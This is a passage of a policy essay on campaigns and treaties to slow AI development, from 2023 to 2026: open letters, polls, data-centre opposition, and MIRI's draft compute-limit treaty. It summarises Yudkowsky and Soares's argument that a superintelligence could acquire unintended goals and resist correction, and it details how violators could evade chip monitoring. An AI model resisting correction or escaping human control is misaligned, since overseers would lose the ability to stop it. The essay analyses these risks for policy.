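People usually reply that the same companies, or similar ones, would have arisen anyway. The modern boom owes a lot to a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton and two students built in 2012, which beat its rivals at recognising images. Google and Baidu were soon bidding for their start-up, and Facebook opened its own AI laboratory in 2013. These events did not depend on warnings about extinction. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Chips were also improving, mainly because people wanted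 better video games.

This is a good reason to think that powerful AI would have arrived without the warnings, but not that it would have arrived as soon. Google already had a capable chatbot in 2022 but had chosen not to release it widely, and it hurried to do so after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The disagreement is about how much of the work done by companies whose founders or early backers were worried about AI would have happened elsewhere. For a rough calculation, suppose these companies account for half of recent progress. If 30 percent of their work would not have happened elsewhere, progress without them would have been 15 percent slower, and ten years of it would have taken nearly twelve. If the figure is 80 percent, it would have taken almost seventeen. Nobody has measured that percentage, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

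The early warnings also differed from the stigma that Miller and others later proposed. Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted someone to build a safe superintelligence, and few people at the time told researchers that it was wrong to try. Their audience learned that AI was important and dangerous, but not that respectable people should refuse to build it. By 2026 a new warning would do less harm of this kind, because almost all ambitious researchers and investors already knew that AI was powerful. Worried people could still join the companies because they believed that someone worse would otherwise build AI, and a norm against joining would have to overcome that belief.

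## Open letters and public campaigns, 2023 to mid-2026

Campaigners outside the AI companies could call for a slowdown without risking their jobs. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly.

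The request was fairly narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue, that existing products could stay on sale, and that very few companies could train a model the pause would cover. Regulators could define "more powerful" by the compute used in a training run. The institute's staff believed that the companies would like a pause but feared their competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the competitive pressure. They cited Asilomar as a precedent, although Berg had expected that approach to fail where economic self-interest divided people.

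More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Kahn (2023) reported on the letter. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Three DeepMind researchers also signed, according to The Decoder. Pranksters added some false names early on, because the letter spread on social media before the institute was ready. The list eventually passed 30,000 names. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

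### What the companies did in those six months

No leading company announced a pause. In April 2023 Altman said that the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. So at least one company, Google, probably spent part of the six months training the kind of model the letter had asked companies to stop training. Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. That month seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models and protect them from theft, but they did not promise to slow down.

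By late September nobody had released a model clearly better than GPT-4. That did not prove the industry had complied, because training runs can take months and companies choose when to disclose them.

### What people were willing to sign

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can make it safe and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it.

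| Statement | What signers asked for | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | None signed |
| May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | All three signed |
| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met | None signed |

The three chief executives signed only the statement that required nothing specific of them. Many of their senior colleagues and several researchers at Chinese universities and companies also signed it. TIME noted that no Meta employees had signed at launch, though the list later included at least two. The obvious explanation for the executives' choice is that the other two proposals would have demanded more of them, but they may also have thought those proposals were wrong. All three run companies that hope to build very powerful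 AI and believe they can do so safely.

The Center for AI Safety wanted its one-sentence statement of May 2023 to create common knowledge that serious people worried about extreme risks, and it probably did. But in Bicchieri's account, a norm also requires people to expect others to comply. After the statement, every chief executive knew that the others regarded extinction as a serious risk, but had no new reason to expect any of them to slow down.

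The 2025 statement attracted a broader group. According to the Center for AI Safety, its signers included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Most of these people had no control over a training run, but they could influence politicians, and only governments can impose a prohibition on an unwilling company.

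### Protests, briefings and a book

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023, when the first letter appeared, to demand a halt to training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to make them safe. Its members protest outside company offices and government summits. In June 2025 several dozen of them staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind in London, accusing the company of breaking a promise to publish safety information about its models. Sixty British parliamentarians later made a similar accusation in an open letter. The promise was specific enough for anyone to check, which made it easier for politicians to join in.

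ControlAI, another campaign group founded in 2023, focuses on legislators. Between late 2024 and May 2025 it briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies, many of whom knew little about the subject. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is good evidence that politicians, much like the researchers Gates interviewed, will listen if someone explains the risk to them in person. It's weaker evidence that they will act, because most supporters were backbenchers or peers who did not control the government's agenda.

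In September 2025 a few protesters went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month and asked the company to stop developing more powerful AI. Michael Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a shorter strike outside Google DeepMind and asked its CEO, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did the same.

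Trazzi's request suits the game between two companies better than a demand that one company stop unilaterally. A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do loses nothing if they refuse, and its promise makes each rival think it more likely to slow down. Hassabis did not make the promise during the strike. In January 2026, an interviewer in Davos asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said "I think so", though nobody has shown that the strike influenced his answer.

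The campaigners' most widely read argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), appeared the same month as the strikes. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody chooses the goals the systems end up with. A superintelligence would therefore probably have goals that its makers did not intend. It would pursue them using resources that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt development everywhere.

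Critics mostly attacked the certainty in the book's title. Many accepted that training can produce unintended goals but thought developers might notice and correct them in weaker systems first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correction that works on a weak system may fail on one strong enough to resist it, and that people get no second attempt. The book became a bestseller, so its argument reached people outside the AI world, but sales don't measure how many of them it convinced.

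### What the public says

Most Americans already wanted slower AI development before nearly all of this campaigning. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 72 percent preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent preferred to speed it up. The campaigns therefore can't have created that majority, though they may have helped keep public attention on the subject.

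*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Asked to describe AI's development, 64 percent of respondents chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

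Poll answers depend on the options offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In an earlier poll, quoted in the comments on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. This result matches the other 64 percent figure by coincidence, since that figure concerns the present pace of all AI and this one concerns a kind of system that many respondents may never have thought about.

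Respondents to these questions could choose caution without giving anything up. Gallup did include a trade-off in a spring 2025 poll, asking whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Slower development is still an abstract drawback, and nobody has asked a large sample how much income or medical progress they would give up to slow AI down.

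The public favours slowing AI development more than the AI researchers did in 2023, when 35 percent of them wanted a slower pace. Concern about AI also crosses party lines, and few Americans think one party handles it better than the other, so the partisan resistance seen in the experiment on political identity is less likely for now.

### Which messages change opinion, and for how long

Campaigners have long argued over whether to talk about extinction or present harms. One worry is that talking about extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three experiments on 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a cause of present harms such as bias, or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people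 more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

So a campaigner can warn about extinction without weakening colleagues who campaign on jobs or bias. The experiments are weaker evidence about later effects, because participants had just read a headline and would naturally have it in mind.

In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock and colleagues tested how long persuasion lasts by randomly assigning people to read opinion articles on policy. The effects had shrunk after ten days but were still measurable after a month. None of the articles was about AI, and the experiment didn't present opposing arguments, whereas voters hear from both sides for years. Any single message about AI will probably lose much of its effect within weeks unless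 people hear it again.

### Data centres

People have done more to obstruct data centres than any other part of AI. Data centres house AI chips and need land, water, electricity and usually a permit, so local residents who could never influence a training run directly can block the building it would run in.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, keeps the most widely used count of data center projects blocked or delayed by local opposition. In the first quarter of 2026 it counted 75 American projects worth about $130 billion, matching all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*). The second-quarter figure was 45 projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in those months (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*). It had found 843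 opposition groups in 49 states. More than 500,000 people signed one petition against a project in Tennessee.

Local moratoria on data centers have also spread quickly. Chang (2026) counted over 300 temporary or permanent bans since 2023, nearly all from 2026, in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*. By October, almost 500 towns, cities and counties had paused data centers, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). These tallies probably use different definitions, so the increase between them is uncertain.

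By 4 November 2026, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). In Ohio, several measures passed with over 70 percent of the vote. A week after the elections, Boise, Idaho, temporarily banned new "mega data centers", although nobody had applied to build one there.

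SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, checked the moratoria against individual projects to estimate how much computing capacity they would delay. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that developers planned about 21 gigawatts in areas with moratoria, but only three projects, with about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Most moratoria applied to a different site, came after the permit or would expire before construction. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027. If all the delayed capacity had been due that year, it would have made up about 6 percent of the total, equivalent to about three weeks of construction.

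The total effect of local opposition is larger than that, though it is hard to say how much larger. The audit left out a statewide pause on grid connections in Texas, where much building is under way. It also covered only moratoria, so it would miss a project cancelled because a council refused to rezone the land. And it could not count sites that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. Independence County in Arkansas, for example, has barred data centres through 2031, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

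Data Center Watch's dollar figures, by contrast, overstate how much local opposition slows construction. A delayed project still opens eventually, and a developer who loses in one county can apply in the next. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that the bans cluster around cities while more of the new construction is going to rural areas. Some of the blocked projects might have failed anyway for lack of money or electricity.

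SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in being right about construction, but it also argues publicly with people who predict delays. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) report in *Datacenters 2027* that 40 campuses totalling more than 24 gigawatts were already at an advanced stage of construction for 2027. Even if no other campuses opened, 2.3 gigawatts would be less than a tenth of that capacity. They also think chips may become scarcer than buildings in 2027 and 2028. If so, blocking one data centre would barely reduce total compute, because the chips meant for it would go into another.

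State governments could change this estimate. New York has imposed a year-long moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. The governors elected in Georgia, Maine and Texas in November called for statewide pauses, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A developer can easily avoid one county, but avoiding both Texas and Georgia would be much harder. Companies could still build abroad, but that would take longer and be subject to any export rules on the chips.

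### Campaigns for faster AI

Opponents of slowing AI also organised. "Effective accelerationism" began online in 2022 among technologists who thought faster technological progress was good in itself and efforts to restrain it were the greater danger. Its best-known founder was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist writing under a pseudonym. The investor Marc Andreessen gave the idea a wider audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), where he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and compared deaths that AI could have prevented to murder.

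Andreessen's argument against delay is strong if AI carries little risk of catastrophe. Suppose that AI would eventually save ten million lives a year through better medicine, and that a slowdown postpones this by a year, causing ten million deaths that AI would have prevented. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Andreessen thinks the danger is imaginary, so he would consider no delay worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain without a halt, so they would accept almost any delay that helped. The two sides mostly agree that the benefits could be enormous, but they disagree about the size of the danger and whether extra time would reduce it.

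The second argument is that China would take the lead in AI if the United States slowed down. President Trump has used it against calls for a slowdown. It seems to persuade governments more than voters, since fewer than half of Americans in the September 2026 poll thought competing with China was very important. But the government conducts any negotiations with China, and if it takes the threat seriously, it can keep racing to develop AI without voters' enthusiasm.

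The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale are major donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. Its network spent millions in the 2026 midterms, in states including South Carolina and Arizona. Ruddock, who is sympathetic to opponents of data centres, writes that the spending achieved little. The industry was not united, since Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

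Weak election results do not prove that the money failed. Candidates win for many reasons, and in 2026 voters cared a great deal about prices. Donors may also gain less from the races they openly fight than from legislators who quietly drop a bill to avoid becoming a target, and that influence is nearly impossible to measure.

### Restricting use while development continues

A coalition of workers, parents, artists and neighbours might restrict how people use AI without slowing the research that frightens Yudkowsky and Soares. Most of its members object to how AI affects them directly. A legislator can satisfy them by forbidding chatbots to pose as therapists or by making data centres pay for their own power lines. Neither rule would stop a company from training a more capable model, and neither would limits on release.

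Rules on use still have some effect on development, because customers help pay for it. If lost sales cut a company's training budget by 10 percent while such budgets grow 2.5-fold a year, the company reaches any given size of training run about six weeks late (ln(1/0.9) divided by ln 2.5 is 0.115 years). If it loses half its budget, the delay is about nine months. Investors who expect the restrictions to be temporary might cover the shortfall, which would prevent any delay.

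A company with spare capacity could even gain computing time for research if the law keeps some of its products off the market, because the chips that would have served those customers could run experiments instead. This is a smaller concern while companies are short of chips and have plenty of other customers.

Campaigners who worry about extinction can reply that a broad coalition trains people to organise, and that legislators who have regulated AI once will find it easier the second time. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that the same person can worry about both extinction and more immediate harms. But sympathy in a survey does not guarantee a place on a legislator's agenda, which has room for only a few AI bills, and the ones about jobs and children have many more supporters.

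Data centres are the main exception, because one that never opens cannot be used to serve customers or train models. But Boise's officials objected to electricity and water use, noise, heat and emissions, all of which a developer can reduce. Some developers already offer to generate their own power or recycle cooling water, although on-site gas plants have brought new objections. Towns that accept such offers will let the data centre open without asking what the company plans to train there.

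## Treaties and legal bans: the designs of 2025 and 2026

A town council can refuse permission for a data centre, but it cannot control what a company trains elsewhere. A national law can control training, but only in one country. The most detailed plan for covering every country is a draft treaty by four researchers at MIRI, published in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades.

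The draft starts with the United States and China but aims for worldwide membership, based on two estimates. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but others did not, the next country would probably reach the same level in a couple of years.

### What the draft would forbid

Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a system for that ability before it exists, so the working rules limit the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in a training run, which inspectors can measure.

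| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over its code and data beforehand, uses only techniques on an approved list, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, partly because many developers have published weights that no treaty could recall, but nobody could retrain them on a large scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its training compute. They also expected better methods to get more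 out of the same compute by the time a treaty took effect. A technical body could allow larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors need to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Each member would have 120 days from the treaty taking effect to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre.

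Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards. This is the easier job, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's disputed status complicates its membership, so the draft suggests that Taiwan accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

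Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

At declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

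### How long a hidden cluster would need

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a violator could try to reach the training limit on one of them. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and roughly twice as many at 8-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half the chip's top speed, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for all 16 chips. At that speed, the cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years.

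Larger clusters are faster but easier to find. The table combines the time each cluster would need with the date by which Scher and colleagues expect governments to have registered it.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

In each row, governments would find the cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden run. The last row conflicts with the treaty's 120-day deadline, which covers every cluster above 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues evidently expect the search for the smallest clusters to continue long after the deadline.

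A violator has faster options than running 16 hidden chips for two years. The limit on retraining an existing model is ten times lower, so the same chips would exceed it in 73 days. A violator could also split a new training run among ten separate clusters of 16 chips, at a cost of about $5 million in 2025 prices. If the clusters could work together efficiently over ordinary internet connections, they would also reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days.

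Better algorithms would shorten all of these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After one year, the hidden cluster could produce in eight months a model that would previously have taken two years. To keep the danger constant, governments would have to lower the limit of 16 chips every year, and after about two and a half years it would be below a single chip. They would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

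### Restricting research

For this reason the draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish anything prohibited, but research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one discovery, the transformer, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

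Research is much harder to inspect than chips, because a small experiment needs little equipment. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that researchers had developed around half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually have to test its ideas on more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

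Scher lists 28 measures that might help. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI program could read a company's code and report only violations, so that foreign inspectors never saw the company's trade secrets. Someone would have to make sure that the program was reliable. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator does; it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Some other precedents are less encouraging. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, but none has ever done so.

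Inspectors could also interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and think that only hundreds of them are critical, which is few enough to track. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and any of them might have a useful idea.

The treaty therefore depends partly on persuasion. Scher and colleagues expect that making dangerous research socially unacceptable would have a large effect, since most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, and the stigma and loss of investment that would come with them, would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative, but the length of the halt depends on it. If progress is proportional to effort, a 90 percent cut would extend the time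 before the chip limit becomes unworkable from two and a half years to about twenty-five. A halt lasting decades is plausible only if nearly all researchers stop, and inspectors alone are unlikely to achieve that.

### Inspectors, violators and outsiders

A council would govern the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. If a country came under suspicion, the council could order a challenge inspection, and the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

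As written, this gives either power a veto over inspections of its own territory. Using the veto would look suspicious, and the other power would still have its spies and satellites, but it might not be able to prove its suspicions. In an earlier version, *Article IV* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, an international agency would have kept what it learned about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. Under the new draft, both powers receive everything the inspectors learn, because Scher and colleagues believe that neither would trust anyone else's analysis. They accept that this increases the risk of leaking secrets.

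Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which gives them a reason to join. Members would start with sanctions and visa bans against a violator or an outsider trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could use what the draft calls Protective Actions, such as sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips or bombing data centres. The attacker would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would promise in advance not to retaliate.

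Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent. The threat of a similar attack might deter a small country, but it is much less believable against China or the United States, because nobody could count on a nuclear power to keep a promise not to retaliate after its data centres had been bombed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning about escalation to nuclear war applies here too. The two main members would keep to the treaty mostly because each would expect the other to find out if it cheated and start racing again.

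The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that any freeze is basically flawed because it fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating. It recommends restraints that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force. These would probably be easier for governments to accept, but they would not slow AI development. Inspections are meant to make suspicion less likely, so the disagreement over a freeze is mainly about how well inspections would work.

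### Ending an agreement without a sudden jump

The MIRI draft has no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and other members could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work. Scher and colleagues concede that these barriers may fail, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and building weapons. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring.

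*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) examines this last stage in more detail. When to lift a limit depends on what the limit is for, and the governments that sign it may disagree about that. One may fear that AI will escape human control and want to wait for better alignment methods. Others may worry more about engineered pandemics, a breakdown of military deterrence or mass unemployment, and each of those would call for a different test. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly describe how a single country may leave early.

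He also points out that a limit on compute slows AI development rather than pausing it. Developers can still improve their algorithms and data, so models trained at the limit keep getting better. After five years at the threefold yearly rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that previously needed 243 times as much compute. Unless governments also restrict research, the limit will gradually stop protecting people from the dangers that prompted it.

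Finke would lift the limit in steps, each after the signatories had met an agreed condition. This avoids the jump in capabilities that critics of a pause expect from a compute overhang. If governments tripled the limit each time, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP would take five steps. Each step would add about as much capability as a year of algorithmic progress, and evaluators could study the new models before the next increase. A fixed end date encourages a sudden jump, because developers who expect no renewal can prepare enormous training runs to start the day the limit expires.

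A good condition for lifting the limit is hard to write because companies would try to satisfy its wording whether or not AI had become safer. If governments required several years without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one. An absence of accidents would also be weak evidence that the more powerful models companies build next would be safe. A council of experts could decide instead, but governments might not want to give it that much power.

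Finke recommends postponing the choice. A new organisation would spend five years working out the conditions while the limit stayed in place. If governments could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave with four months' notice. The notice period is short because a country outside the agreement might start to catch up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

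Restrictions in the MIRI draft stay until the United States and China both agree to relax them, while those in Finke's plan lapse unless governments agree to continue them. A government that wanted to resume racing could refuse to extend Finke's agreement, but it would have to withdraw from MIRI's and surrender its chips. That probably makes Finke's version easier to sign and less likely to last.

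Both designs may have less time than they appear to. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause while the world's supply of compute keeps growing. As compute grows, a secret project can reach the paused frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In the model, cooperation lasts until about month 25 when both countries do matching safety research and can verify each other's. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32. The MIRI draft partly addresses this problem by letting the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Under Finke's plan, by contrast, the limit would have to last five years before anyone had settled the conditions for raising it.

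### Shorter bans

Other proposals omit most of these provisions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty by ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti, would have banned AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. His newer proposal, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, would ban superintelligence itself and sets no numerical limit.

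On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a pause and a ban, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They unveiled the bill later that month.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would enforce it | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | A US–Chinese council with inspectors | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage or military strikes |
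| Miotti (2026) | Superintelligence | Each member at home, and members together abroad | Export controls and sanctions |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence for good, and other advanced AI until safety rules exist | A new US government department | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

Miotti's proposed ban on superintelligence is the easiest to explain to a legislator, but someone has to decide when a model counts as superintelligence. By then it may be too late, which is why Scher and colleagues want to stop training far below the level they fear. Miotti compares his ban to nuclear non-proliferation, which people also thought unrealistic, and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Scher and colleagues point out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb despite the non-proliferation treaty. On Miotti's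 own account of the danger, a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one such failure, although a nuclear treaty can survive several.

The American bill also has a problem with its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might cover some models already on sale in 2026. The announcement of 3 September uses a stricter definition, describing systems that surpass human intelligence. The wording Congress passes could decide whether the law bans a future technology or existing products.

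The bill's pause would last until the new department had written its rules, and developers would then need federal approval to release advanced systems. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not other countries joined. If Scher and colleagues are right that the American lead is about six months, it could disappear before the department finished its rules. Sanders and Casar would presumably reply that being first doesn't help if nobody can control the result.

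Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. In March, Sanders had tried to limit a physical input instead with his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. That would be much easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because construction can be observed without defining intelligence, but companies could continue training in their existing data centres.

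### Waiting for rivals, or for danger

Some campaigners want limits on AI development to become binding only once rivals accept them too. PauseAI wants the United States to pause but treats a global treaty as its main goal, arguing that no country or company will give up its advantage for long unless the others do the same. In Davos, Hassabis set the same condition when asked about a pause.

A treaty can be written to take effect only after certain countries have ratified it. No country then has to slow down alone, but each can wait for another to go first. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests required ratification by 44 named countries, and in 2025 it had still not taken effect because several of them had not ratified it. Most nuclear powers stopped testing anyway. This is some reason to think an AI treaty could influence behaviour without taking effect, but a nuclear test is much easier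 to detect than a training run.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which governments would agree now to pause if their AI safety institutes judged that the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. This requires little of governments at first, and it addresses the objection that a pause would come before the danger is real. The drawback is that the evidence of danger may come from a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would then have to control how people used that model as well as what they trained next.

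Scher and colleagues admit that nobody has the political will for the agreement they propose. They outline a gradual route that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, a hotline and shared information about AI. The two governments would then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. The early steps require little and would help governments learn to check on each other, which would be useful even if they never agreed to a halt.

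Advocates of these treaties also expect leaders to act once they understand the risk, since a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be reason enough. But many AI researchers believe the risk is about that high and keep working, and a government that believes the same may still fear its rival more.

### Would the 2025 design still work?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that their proposed agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it immediately. They warned that this might change as AI advanced. A year later, two of their assumptions look weaker.

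The draft assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by one of the draft's four authors, cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. A model that would have taken the hidden cluster of 16 chips two years to train with the methods of November 2025 would now take eight months at the threefold rate and 12 days at the sixtyfold rate. The draft lets the technical body lower its limits quickly, subject to approval from both powers within thirty days. But at the sixtyfold rate, the training limit would have to fall almost to the level where the draft requires no monitoring.

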